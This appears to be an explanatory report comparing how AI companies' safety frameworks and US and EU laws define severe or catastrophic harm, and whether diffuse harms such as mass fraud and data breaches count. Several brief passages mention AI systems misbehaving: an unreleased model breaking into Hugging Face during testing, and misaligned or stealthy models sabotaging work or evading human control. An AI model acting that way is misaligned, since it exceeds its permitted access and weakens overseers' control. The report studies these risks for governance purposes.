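# Whether AI companies' capability thresholds count diffuse mass harms such as population-scale data breaches

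## What a capability threshold is and what makes a harm diffuse

Companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, publish safety frameworks that describe which dangerous abilities they test their models for and what they will do if a model has one. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a model requires stronger safeguards. Most thresholds concern biological and chemical weapons, hacking, or AI systems that do AI research or act without human direction. These thresholds are meant to guard against disasters, such as an engineered epidemic or an attack on a country's infrastructure.

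Plenty of serious damage is what this report calls diffuse mass harm, which is large in total but so spread out over people, incidents or years that no single part of it looks catastrophic. For example, thieves copy the personal records of half a country's adults, or swindlers take modest sums from a great many pensioners. People also gradually lose control over who knows where they live and what illnesses they have. It is hard to say whether capability thresholds count such harm, partly because "count" can mean different things.

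### From a harm to a safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, starts by defining severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI's staff then write a threat model, which describes who might use an AI model to cause harm on that scale and how. One such person is a would-be terrorist with a basic technical background and no experience of making weapons. OpenAI therefore sets its High threshold at the point where a model can give such a novice meaningful help, beyond the tools available in 2021, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. If tests indicate that a model has reached this threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse in place before releasing it, and must protect the model itself against theft. A higher threshold, Critical, applies to a model that could, for instance,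 enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new pathogen. If a model reaches it, OpenAI undertakes to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be adequate.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence on AI risks, calls a rule of this kind an if-then commitment. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, a notice on its website, the first model to reach a Critical threshold, the one for cybersecurity. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI had by then begun to rewrite the framework, so the details of the 2025 text may change.

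Crossing a threshold does not settle whether the company may release the model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, describes two thresholds in sequence, one for the model's ability and another for the risk that remains once safeguards are in place. The company normally judges for itself whether each has been crossed. Companies vary in how firmly they bind themselves. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do whatever its competitors do from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic declines to follow alone. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a nonprofit's report card on AI companies, says the companies' frameworks "have weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds.

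The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) compares capability with two other bases for deciding when safeguards apply, computing power and risk. A threshold based on the computing power used to train a model is easy to apply but predicts danger poorly, since a small model can be dangerous and a large one harmless. A risk threshold, which combines the probability of a harm with its size, would be closest to what people care about. Aviation regulators use one, a tolerated rate of catastrophic failure per flight hour, but they have long records of failures to draw on and AI companies do not. Capability thresholds are a compromise, because companies can test for capabilities and these have some connection with harm. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, found capability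 thresholds in nine of the twelve frameworks that companies had published.

The compromise suits some harms better than others. Total harm is the number of incidents multiplied by the average loss in each. A weapon that could start an epidemic could cause enormous losses in a single incident, so it makes sense to ask whether a model could help somebody succeed even once. Fraud does its harm through many smaller losses. If, to use invented numbers, swindlers carry out a million frauds a year at $500 each, and a new model lets them carry out 1.2 million, the harm added by the model is 200,000 × $500, or $100 million a year. A test of ability would probably miss this increase, because last year's model and a competent clerk can also write a persuasive letter, and the damage depends on how many people send such letters and how many they send.

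The Forum acknowledges that capability thresholds alone may miss how people use a system after its release. A company can include volume in its description of a capability, and OpenAI partly does this with its High threshold for cybersecurity, which covers models that remove bottlenecks to scaling up attacks. But testing a model before release is still a poor way to measure what a million users will do with it afterwards.

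Anthropic published the first of these frameworks in September 2023, according to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), and OpenAI (2023) followed with a trial version in December. The practice became something like an industry norm in May 2024, when sixteen companies agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to publish frameworks "focused on severe risks", to set thresholds beyond which those risks would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep the risks below the thresholds. The commitments do not define "severe", so each company had to supply its own definition.

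### Four ways for a harm to be diffuse

A harm can be spread over many people, so that each victim bears a small share of it, or over many separate incidents. It can also build up over years, or consist of losses that are neither deaths nor easily priced, such as a stranger knowing someone's medical history. These features often occur together, but some harms have only some of them.

If thieves break into one company and copy the records of 150 million people, the breach is a single event with dispersed victims. Under a definition of severe harm that includes everything that follows from one event, the number of victims makes the breach more likely to count. Thousands of small frauds by unconnected swindlers are dispersed over incidents as well as people. A single-incident clause counts deaths or losses only if they arise from one event, so the most it could count from any of these frauds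 is one victim's savings. However, the frauds are easy to price because the victims lost money, while much of what the breach victims lost has no price.

Thieves may copy the records in a data breach in one night, but they and their customers may then use them for years, possibly in thousands of small frauds. Whether this is one incident or thousands depends on whether one counts the theft or the frauds that follow, and a definition limited to "one incident" may not settle which to count.

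Other harms combine these features differently. If shops add face recognition to their cameras one branch at a time, eventually a person can hardly cross a city without leaving a record. This is privacy erosion, a gradual loss of people's control over information about them, and here it involves no theft. It has no date, and it is hard to say what would count as an incident. At the other extreme, a forged sexual image of one schoolgirl has only the last of the four features. The harm is grave and has no obvious price, but it falls on one person through one act. It becomes a mass harm when many people do the same to many victims, though no victim's share of it is small.

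Companies readily count a pandemic caused by a weapon, although it too would reach millions of people in many countries over months or years, and every infection is in some sense a separate event. Anthropic uses COVID-19 as the yardstick for the weapons in one of its thresholds. Such a pandemic is easy to count partly because a death is a total loss to the person who dies, however many others die as well. Deaths are also easy to add up, and these would all go back to one release. A widespread harm becomes diffuse, in the sense that makes it hard to count, when each person's share is small or when there is no common event or common unit by which to add the shares.

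A definition's counting unit is the scope over which it adds up harm, such as one event, one model, one year or all uses of a technology. The choice of unit can matter more than the figure a company sets as its limit. In the invented fraud example, the loss is $500 if counted by event, $600 million if counted by year (most of which would have happened anyway), and $100 million if counted as the added harm from one model. Harm can also be spread thinly among its causes, as well as among its victims. If the extra frauds come in equal parts from the models of ten competing companies, each company can truthfully report that its own model added $10 million. The Frontier Model Forum calls a similar concern "risk creep", in which many models each raise the danger by an amount too small to cross anyone's threshold, and the amounts compound.

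The Forum considers safety frameworks especially valuable for risks with four features: the AI model adds to the danger beyond what existing tools pose, the harm could be severe and large in scale, there is a credible path to it, and its effects could be instantaneous or irreversible. Diffuse harms fit the third feature fairly well, because fraud and data theft happen every day, whereas the case for AI-assisted epidemics rests largely on tests and forecasts. Some diffuse harms might also reach the Forum's scale for economic damage, which is tens of billions of dollars.

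The other two marks are harder to meet. Criminals stole data and money long before they had language models, so a company can reply that its model is only a slightly better tool. And if a harm builds up over years, banks, police and legislators have time to respond, so it is less obvious that anyone should hold back a model because of it. The argument about time seems fairly strong for fraud, where a bank can sometimes refund the victim. It is weaker for exposed medical records, because nobody can make strangers forget them, and under the Forum's wording, effects need only be instantaneous *or* irreversible.

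### What it means to count a harm

Someone who asks whether a framework counts mass data theft may want to know whether the theft meets the company's definition of severe harm. That depends on how the definition is worded and how much the harm adds up to, and a large enough theft could well qualify.

Mass data theft can trigger safeguards by itself only if it meets a company's definition of severe harm and the company has also written a threshold for some ability that leads to it. It could meet the definition and still have no threshold, as even some of the gravest harms do. OpenAI lists help with nuclear and radiological weapons among the abilities that could cause severe harm, but its 2025 framework has no High or Critical threshold for them. The company is still studying the subject and would heighten safeguards in consultation with the US government.

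In this sense most diffuse harms do not count. Bengio and colleagues found that most frameworks concentrate on weapons, advanced hacking and autonomous AI, and give less emphasis to unlawful surveillance and non-consensual intimate imagery. But METR records that the chip company NVIDIA covers unlawful discrimination at scale and that Cohere, a Canadian developer, covers child sexual exploitation. It also notes that both companies emphasise the risks of particular domains instead of focusing solely on catastrophe.

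Third, the questioner might be asking whether safeguards that a company adopts because of one harm incidentally reduce another. So for data theft, "yes", "no" and "to some extent" can all be correct answers under the same framework, depending on what the questioner means.

Safeguards built for other harms vary in how much they incidentally protect people from diffuse ones. The filters that Anthropic maintains against help with chemical and biological weapons will not stop anyone from drafting a fraudulent letter. Monitoring for hackers is more promising, since a person who wants to copy a hospital's patient records and a person who wants to shut the hospital down may begin with the same intrusion. Security around a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, gives some protection against nearly every misuse, because a thief who had the weights could run the model without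 any filters. But nobody designed these safeguards for diffuse harms, and perhaps nobody has tested them against those harms. A company that narrows a filter because weapons experts find it too broad has no particular reason to check what else the filter was blocking.

Companies can still address harms that their frameworks leave out. Anthropic deals with concerns other than catastrophe through its Usage Policy, the rules that its users must follow, and through research on AI's effects on society. OpenAI likewise applies safety measures to many harms below the level it counts as severe. These measures can protect people, and for fraud they may do more good than any threshold would. But a company enforcing a usage policy usually closes a swindler's account after the fraud has started, while a capability threshold can require it to withhold the model until safeguards are ready.

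## How the companies' own frameworks define severe harm

The companies that signed the Seoul commitments define severe harm in different ways and at different levels. OpenAI set figures for deaths and economic damage, while Anthropic relies on the plain meaning of the word "catastrophic". Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, ranks severe harm above "significant" harm but gives no figure for either in its main text. Meta (2025) started from a list of outcomes it wanted to prevent, and the second version of its framework, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, does the same.

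| Framework | What counts as severe | Counting unit | Domains with thresholds | Lesser harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 (April 2025) | Thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | Not stated; in practice, one threat model | Biological and chemical weapons; hacking; AI self-improvement | Other safety measures |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 (July 2026) | The most severe harms AI could do, such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems | None, since there is no figure to reach | Known chemical and biological weapons; new ones; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Usage Policy and research on societal impacts |
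| Google, version 3.1 (April 2026) | "Severe" harm, with a lower grade of "significant" harm | Expected harm added by the model, compared with a world without generative AI | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; AI research and misalignment | Google's wider responsibility and safety practices |
| Meta, version 2 | Specific catastrophic outcomes | One outcome, reached through a threat scenario | Chemical and biological weapons; hacking; loss of control | Wider AI governance practices |

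### How much harm, added up over what

OpenAI's definition covers either death or grave injury to "thousands" of people or "hundreds of billions" of dollars in losses, so a harm can qualify without injuring anybody. But the financial threshold is much harder to reach. If the thresholds are at least 2,000 people and at least $200 billion, OpenAI in effect equates one death or grave injury with $100 million in losses. Governments usually assume a far lower figure when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. The high financial threshold matters for diffuse harms because most of them cause financial loss or distress and kill few people. At $500 per victim, it would take 400 million additional frauds to cause $200 billion in losses. It is also unclear what counts as a grave injury, and whether lasting mental illness after blackmail, for example, would qualify.

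On a literal reading, those 400 million frauds would count, because OpenAI's definition doesn't require the losses to come from one attack, one user or one year. But without a time limit, any steady loss will eventually pass $200 billion. The model in the invented example above, which added 200,000 frauds a year, would reach that total in 2,000 years. Somebody has to choose a sensible period, and OpenAI leaves that to the staff who write its threat models. They ask whether a plausible threat model in some area of capability would produce severe harm, so the closest thing to a counting unit is one threat model, meaning one account of who does what with the AI.

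OpenAI's definition of severe harm can cover many separate events. For its High threshold for biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI warns of a rise in the "likelihood and frequency" of terrorist attacks, and frequency matters only if attacks are added together. This implies that OpenAI already adds up harm caused by unconnected people. Its definition could cover fraud in the same way, without any change in wording, if the total harm were large enough.

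Anthropic defines catastrophic risk without a numerical threshold. It means the risk of the most severe harms that advanced AI could do, such as existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic uses the term in its plain meaning and deals with legal definitions in separate documents. If fraud cost a hundred million people $1,000 each, the total would be $100 billion, yet most people would hesitate to say that it had destabilised any global system. They would hesitate less if the victims' neighbours had stopped trusting banks or online payments. A diffuse harm can therefore qualify through its effect on an institution that everybody depends on, even if nobody can work out the total, but the institution would have to be close to breaking down.

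Anthropic's policy opens with a broad aim, that the benefits of its models to the world should exceed their costs, which must include ordinary losses from fraud. Its thresholds are much narrower. For weapons that people with a basic technical education could make, Anthropic recommends that developers make a strong argument that individual users and fairly small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. The same test applied to fraud would miss the combined losses caused by ten thousand unconnected fraudsters, because none of them would cause catastrophic harm alone.

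Google calls its thresholds for severe harm critical capability levels. A model reaches one of the levels for misuse if its help to wrongdoers results in "additional expected harm at severe scale". In probability theory, expected harm is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. A certain loss of $100 million a year therefore counts the same as a 1-in-2,000 chance each year of losing $200 billion. If Google means that this sum has to reach a severe scale, its wording suits diffuse harm better than OpenAI's or Anthropic's, because many small losses can add up to a severe total.

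Google may mean something narrower, that the model makes a single severe harm more likely. Its definition of a lower level for weapons suggests this, because it refers to attacks that could do "significant but not severe harm", which seems to treat severity as a property of the attack. The narrower reading is hard to apply to manipulation, which Google also covers. The harm would come from many conversations, and it is not obvious which of them would be the severe event.

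In 2025, Meta defined a catastrophic outcome as one with large-scale, devastating and potentially irreversible effects. Its list of such outcomes included a fully automated break-in at a well-defended company, for instance to demand a ransom or steal its most valuable intellectual property. Few companies have $200 billion to lose, so Meta was apparently willing to call a harm catastrophic well below OpenAI's figure. An advantage of using a list is that the company can include a harm because its experts take it seriously, without first showing that it reaches some total.

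The Future of Life Institute's complaint about missing numerical thresholds applies to most of these texts. The companies usually say that the science is not ready. Meta wrote in 2025 that nobody could yet definitively measure "uplift", the help that a model adds to what people could do without it. Anthropic says that it cannot currently specify in great detail beforehand which tests will show that a model has passed a threshold, and Google expects its assessments to involve some subjective analysis. These are fair reasons for not putting a number on a model's contribution to a harm, but weaker reasons for not saying how much harm would be severe. A company can decide that before it has tested anything, as OpenAI did.

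### Tests other than size

OpenAI writes thresholds only for what it calls tracked categories, and a capability belongs in one if the risk from it meets five criteria. OpenAI drew partly on Meta's 2025 framework, which had four similar ones. In OpenAI's version the risk must be:

1. Plausible: one can identify a causal path by which frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, would enable a severe harm.
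2. Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests of abilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. Severe: at least one plausible threat model in the area would lead to harm on the scale of the definition.
4. Net new: without frontier AI, nobody could bring about the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of perpetrator, using the tools of about 2021.
5. Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the severe harm immediately, or it is inevitable because nobody has a feasible remedy.

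Widespread fraud is plainly plausible, and whether it is severe is a matter of arithmetic.

Diffuse mass harms fit OpenAI's measurability criterion less well. OpenAI can test how convincingly a model writes to a pensioner, but the score does not measure how many letters scammers will send. Meta did not list measurability separately in 2025, but it wanted its staff to be able to simulate at least one scenario leading to the harm. They could probably simulate a scam that a model conducts from the first message to the payment. It is harder to imagine them simulating how a country's people lose control over their personal information over ten years.

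Under the fourth criterion, "net new", OpenAI counts a crime older than AI as new if AI lets people commit it on a larger scale or at a lower cost, or puts it within reach of people who could not have managed it before. The criterion uses the tools of 2021 as a fixed baseline, which partly remedies what the Frontier Model Forum calls risk creep. Suppose that each of three successive models cuts the cost of running a scam by a fifth. Comparing each model with the one before shows three modest reductions of 20 per cent, but compared with the tools of 2021, the third model has cut the cost to about 51 per cent of what it was (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

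Google also uses a fixed baseline, a world without generative AI, and Anthropic mentions the best models of 2023 in its threshold for new kinds of weapons. In 2025, Meta referred only to "existing tools and resources". Under that wording, the baseline would advance whenever a company released a better model, so a series of small improvements might never count as new.

A fixed baseline loses some of its benefit once a model crosses a threshold, because the companies then consider what their competitors have released when deciding which safeguards are enough. Google reasons that if other public models are just as capable and have few safeguards, its own release probably adds little risk. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the internal committee that recommends safeguards, also takes other companies' models into account, but OpenAI sets more conditions than Google. It will lower its safeguards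 because of a competitor's release only if it has rigorously confirmed the release, announces the change, judges that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and remains more protective than the competitor. If ten companies reasoned as Google does, each could decide that its own contribution to fraud was slight.

Whether a threshold covers diffuse harm also depends on how much a model must contribute to that harm. Under Meta's 2025 text, a model reached the highest threshold if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. Hardly any model could do that for fraud, which people have long committed without AI. A lower threshold applied to models that gave significant help. The current version instead refers to models that would "substantially contribute" to a scenario. This test suits diffuse harm better, since a model might contribute substantially to a million frauds without being indispensable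 to any of them. However, widespread fraud and scams would have to be covered under cybersecurity, because they fit under neither chemical and biological weapons nor loss of control.

Applying the fifth criterion again depends on whether harm is measured per victim or in total. A victim of fraud usually feels the loss at once, or when the bank statement arrives, but the total takes years to grow large enough to count as a severe harm. OpenAI's wording concerns when people feel the *severe* harms, which suggests the total. Fraud would then have to qualify as irremediable instead, which would be hard to argue while banks can block payments and police can arrest people.

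OpenAI applies the criteria with some latitude. It tracks AI self-improvement, the ability of AI to speed up AI research, although faster research does not itself cause deaths. OpenAI worries that dangerous abilities would then appear faster than its oversight could handle, and it concedes that the consequences are hard to predict. It is evidently willing to track a capability whose path to harm is long and uncertain, as long as the eventual harm could be enormous. A supporter of thresholds for diffuse harm might ask why a short, well-documented path to a harm that is large but not enormous should count for less. OpenAI's answer is that it deliberately set a high bar so that the gravest risks would get attention in proportion to their size.

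### The disagreement over persuasion

In April 2025 OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, a model's ability to change what people believe or do, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). OpenAI's announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), said the company would address persuasion through its Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, and by restricting the use of its tools for political campaigning or lobbying. It would also continue to investigate misuse, including covert influence operations. None of these measures sets a level of persuasive ability at which OpenAI would have to hold a model back.

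OpenAI said that persuasion risks do not fit its criteria and that many of them need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". It gave examples of its own contribution, including work on a shared technical standard for showing where media came from and support for state laws on the subject in Florida and California.

OpenAI did not say which of the criteria persuasion fails. It may fail on severity, because it would be difficult to trace thousands of deaths to persuasive text, or on speed, because populations tend to change their minds slowly and other people can argue back. In the same revision, OpenAI put nuclear and radiological weapons in its research categories, a list of capabilities that do not meet the criteria but might still contribute to severe harm. It left persuasion off this list as well, which suggests that it saw a more basic problem than a shortage of good tests.

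Google came to a different conclusion about much the same ability. It has a critical capability level for harmful manipulation, which a model reaches if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes contexts, with additional expected harm at severe scale. Google calls this level exploratory and warns that the level may change substantially. It thinks the harm would develop relatively slowly and that society has its own defences. Google still includes manipulation in its framework, and uses these points to decide how much security the model's weights need and to argue against measures that would hinder innovation. Even so, it recommends the same level of security for manipulation as for the weapons and cyberattack thresholds.

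Both companies look to society for part of the defence, but only OpenAI removed the ability from its framework. Google's approach seems more coherent. If society can defend itself against a harm, a company may not need such expensive safeguards, but the harm may still be large. OpenAI could reply that it wrote its framework for dangers nobody else can stop once a model is released, and that a document covering everything would do less about those dangers. This argument for dividing the work has some force, but it holds only as long as someone is dealing well with the harms the framework leaves out.

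Google's level would cover less than its name might suggest, because the change in belief or behaviour has to come about "over the course of interactions with the model". A chatbot that spends three months winning a widower's trust fits that description, but a swindler who has a model draft a thousand letters and sends them himself does not obviously fit, because the recipients never interact with the model.

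### Which dangers have thresholds

Anthropic has four thresholds, which cover known chemical and biological weapons, new weapons of the same kinds, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. Anthropic worries that a misaligned system, meaning one whose aims differ from those its makers intended, could carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely. The automated research threshold covers models that could do, or dramatically speed up, the work of top research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. None of the four concerns fraud or personal data, and hacking has no threshold of its own.

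The last two thresholds are still relevant to diffuse harms. Anthropic worries that fast research might threaten international security or upset the global balance of power, neither of which can be measured in deaths or dollars. Apparently, Anthropic will set a threshold for a harm that has no obvious unit of measurement. Its list is also headed "Capability or usage threshold", and the threshold for misaligned systems depends partly on how heavily people rely on those systems and how much access the systems have to sensitive assets. A threshold for fraud would also need to account for usage, because the damage grows with use.

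Google's newest addition is a second, lower tier of "tracked capability levels", which cover "significant" risks that may arise before a model reaches a critical level. One covers models that could help people with low to medium resources carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks of less than severe scale. Another covers models with enough stealth and awareness of their own situation that Google cannot rule out their significantly undermining human control. At both tiers, Google assesses the risk that remains after safeguards. For a critical level, it also requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the model is safe enough to release.

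A lower tier could cover diffuse harm, and Google says it may add tracked levels for other risks. So far it has none for cyberattacks or manipulation, the two domains where fraud and data theft would fit best. The existing level for weapons lowers only the size of the attack that counts, while a fraud threshold would have to add up many attacks, each far too small to be "significant".

Omissions from these lists matter because of how the companies clear their models. For the purposes of its framework, Google treats a model that has reached none of its levels as posing an acceptable risk for further development and release. OpenAI applies its framework only to releases that could plausibly reach a threshold that an earlier safeguards report does not already cover. Neither company has to show that a model will not increase fraud, or estimate by how much it might. Google does consider the facts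 that such an estimate would require, including how widely people will use the model and how often they have misused similar ones, but mainly when it judges the safeguards on a model that has already reached a level.

The companies can add to their lists of risks. Meta holds workshops with experts to look for new catastrophic outcomes and designs new tests when it finds one. The current version of its framework also names outcomes that need more research before Meta can set thresholds for them. Google says that it continues to look for other domains of severe risk, and OpenAI reviews its categories periodically. But any addition must meet the company's own definition of severe or catastrophic harm, so these definitions determine future entries as well as current ones.

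METR compared twelve frameworks, including those of Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, and most of the field fits the pattern that Bengio and colleagues found, a concentration on weapons, advanced hacking and autonomous AI. NVIDIA and Cohere are the exceptions already mentioned, since they address unlawful discrimination and child sexual exploitation. This is probably because they start by asking what could go wrong when customers use their products in a particular line of business, and a company that does so will encounter biased decisions and abusive images long before engineered plagues.

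All four large developers in the table say they deal with lesser harms outside their frameworks. Meta requires a risk review for new launches across the company, and Google says its other practices may lead to stricter safeguards than its framework requires. These assurances have some substance, since a launch review can delay a product. But outsiders cannot tell from the frameworks how much fraud or loss of privacy would be too much, whereas they can look up roughly how good a model must be at helping with weapons before OpenAI has to act.

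### Revisions under way

The companies revise these definitions often. Anthropic has issued nine versions of its policy since September 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. METR's comparison refers to versions that Anthropic, Google and Meta have since replaced. Recently, OpenAI removed persuasion and made AI self-improvement its own category, Meta added loss of control to the two domains it had in 2025, and Google introduced its lower tier for weapons and misalignment. None of these changes added a diffuse harm, and the persuasion category that OpenAI removed was the closest to one.

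OpenAI's framework is the most likely to change next. In May 2026, when it published a separate document about its legal duties, OpenAI (2026) still called the framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. In August, as Constantin reported, the company decided that the framework, which dates mostly from December 2023, no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from the same day, cites two events that had shown the growing risks. One was a security incident in which an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during testing. The other was early evidence that OpenAI's Astra model might reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

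By early December 2026 OpenAI seems not to have published a third version. It was still applying the April 2025 text in September, when it confirmed that Astra had reached the threshold. Later that month, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it was working on a framework to codify the safety documentation it wants developers to have before they continue a frontier training run. Its November statement, *Managing frontier AI risk*, covers containing models during research, monitoring them inside the company and guarding against misuse after release. The events that prompted the rewrite concerned hacking and containment, so there is little reason to expect it to broaden the definition of severe harm.

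## How laws define catastrophic and systemic risk

AI companies choose the definitions in their voluntary frameworks, but laws in California, New York and the European Union also define the harm that these companies must plan for. The two state laws cover only harm from a single incident above a fixed size. EU law sets no fixed size and includes effects on people's rights and on society as a whole.

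### Fifty people or a billion dollars

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Its main duties apply to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Their frameworks must address "catastrophic risk", which is a "foreseeable and material risk" that such a model will make a material contribution to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people". The alternative is more than $1 billion "in damage to, or loss of, property arising from a single incident". The incident must also involve a model doing at least one of the following:

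1. providing "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
2. acting with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, "including theft by false pretense";
3. evading the control of its developer or user.

These figures are far lower than those in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Yet unconnected frauds could qualify more easily under OpenAI's definition, because it has no single-incident clause. In the invented example, the added frauds would cost their victims $1 billion over ten years, but in California the loss to compare with the $1 billion threshold would still be the $500 lost in a single fraud.

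The Legislature did not define "incident". Suppose one AI agent, working unsupervised, tricks 2.1 million people out of $500 each in a week. The total is $1.05 billion, and theft by false pretense (getting someone's property by lying) is on the list. The campaign would count as catastrophic if it is a single incident, but not if each deception is a separate one. A court would have some reason to treat it as a single incident, because SB 53 is to "be liberally construed to effectuate its purposes". That argument would be much weaker if ten thousand people had each run their own copy of the agent.

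Most fraud would fail an earlier test in the definition because a human supervises the model. A fraudster who reads a model's letters before sending them is supervising it, and so is a hacker who directs it step by step, even though the Legislature's findings mention AI-enabled hacking as a danger. It is less clear whether someone who gives an agent one instruction and leaves it to run alone is supervising it. As agents need less supervision, more crime will meet this part of the definition without any change in the law.

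The law also limits which losses count toward the $1 billion. Property can be tangible or intangible, so stolen money counts and stolen trade secrets probably do, but a fall in a company's share price does not, however large. The Legislature did not say whether a person's medical history is property, and "loss" is an awkward word for it when a thief copies the records and leaves the originals in place.

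One could argue that "serious injury" includes severe psychological harm, since the Legislature specified "bodily injury" and "serious physical injury" elsewhere in SB 53. That reading might cover people whom an unsupervised model had blackmailed over intimate images, but hardly everyone whose address had leaked.

The Legislature excluded three kinds of risk. The first is risk from information that people could find in much the same form without an AI model. The second is risk of harm involving a model combined with other software, if the model did not materially contribute to the harm. The third is risk from lawful activity of the federal government. This last exclusion would cover lawful surveillance by federal agencies, however many people they watched.

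SB 53 lets companies plan for harms outside its definition of catastrophic risk. It sets no capability thresholds and only requires a company to describe how it defines and assesses its own. But California's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own framework, which gives companies a reason to leave additional promises out of the framework. A developer might face this penalty for failing to follow a fraud threshold in its SB 53 framework, but probably wouldn't if the threshold were in a separate policy.

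A narrow definition also has good reasons behind it. Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, which includes any harm from a catastrophic risk that comes about. The developer can usually find out whether an event has killed more than 50 people, but it could not easily say on which day a slow loss of privacy became reportable. SB 53 also leaves other legal duties in place, so a narrow definition does not make fraud or data theft lawful. The law bars California's cities and counties from making new rules about how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk, so a wider definition would have blocked more local rules.

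California's definition of catastrophic risk is unlikely to change soon. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but the Legislature did not ask it to review the definition of catastrophic risk.

### New York's version

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. The final version does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

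New York's original RAISE Act bill was stricter than the final law. It would have banned deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or billion-dollar losses, according to the law firm Falcon Rappaport & Berkman's summary, *New York’s RAISE Act Is Now Law*. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, Governor Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's text, then negotiated a compromise with its sponsor. The final law omits the ban, and the New York Legislature's *Section 1420* (2026) now defines catastrophic risk exactly as California does, with the same figures, causes, exclusions and single-incident clause.

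New York differs from California in how it will apply the definition. Under the amended text of the New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, companies have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and a repeated violation can cost them $3 million. From 2028, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services must publish an annual report that includes any updates it recommends to the law. Unlike California's reviewers, the office's staff could propose a different definition of catastrophic risk.

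Congress may yet adopt a federal definition. By December 2026, its members had proposed the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, but none had become law. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, so a federal definition could also matter in California.

### Systemic risk in the European Union

The EU's AI Act defines "systemic risk" by three conditions. The risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must significantly affect the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety or security, fundamental rights, or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which runs from the model's developer through the companies that build products on it.

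This definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial loss, and it doesn't require the harm to come from a single incident. The European Commission's *Article 3*, a page of the Act's definitions, describes risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity, but doesn't specify how many people or events to include when measuring severity. Since reach can make an impact significant, a harm that is slight for each person could count if the model has enough users. The Future of Life Institute's *Recital 110*, a page of the Act's preamble, mentions negative effects on economic security and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content, and adds that systemic risks grow with a model's reach as well as its capabilities.

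Companies can follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) to show that they meet their duties under the Act. Independent experts drafted this voluntary code. Every company that signs its safety chapter must assess four named risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents;
- loss of control over a model;
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
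- harmful manipulation of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. They first list the risks their models could pose that might be systemic. They then analyse the nature and sources of these risks to decide which are systemic.

The first of these steps covers privacy, personal data and discrimination. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the Code's text, includes an appendix of examples that signatories "will draw upon" when they compile their lists. The examples include risks to "non-discrimination, privacy and the protection of personal data", risks to economic security, and risks from child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. Signatories therefore have to consider mass privacy harm, but they do not have to treat it as a systemic risk.

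### Whether a company may leave privacy out

A company could lawfully conclude that mass privacy harm is not a systemic risk, provided it has examined the question and has a good reason. The most likely reason is that the harm is not specific to high-impact capabilities. For example, criminals might use a new model to search stolen records for the people who would be easiest to blackmail. If an older, cheaper model does this equally well, the company can argue that the risk does not come from the most advanced capabilities, even if the criminals have millions of victims. This argument would be harder to make about a model that could do something new, such as working out who wrote an anonymous post from scattered clues about the writer's life.

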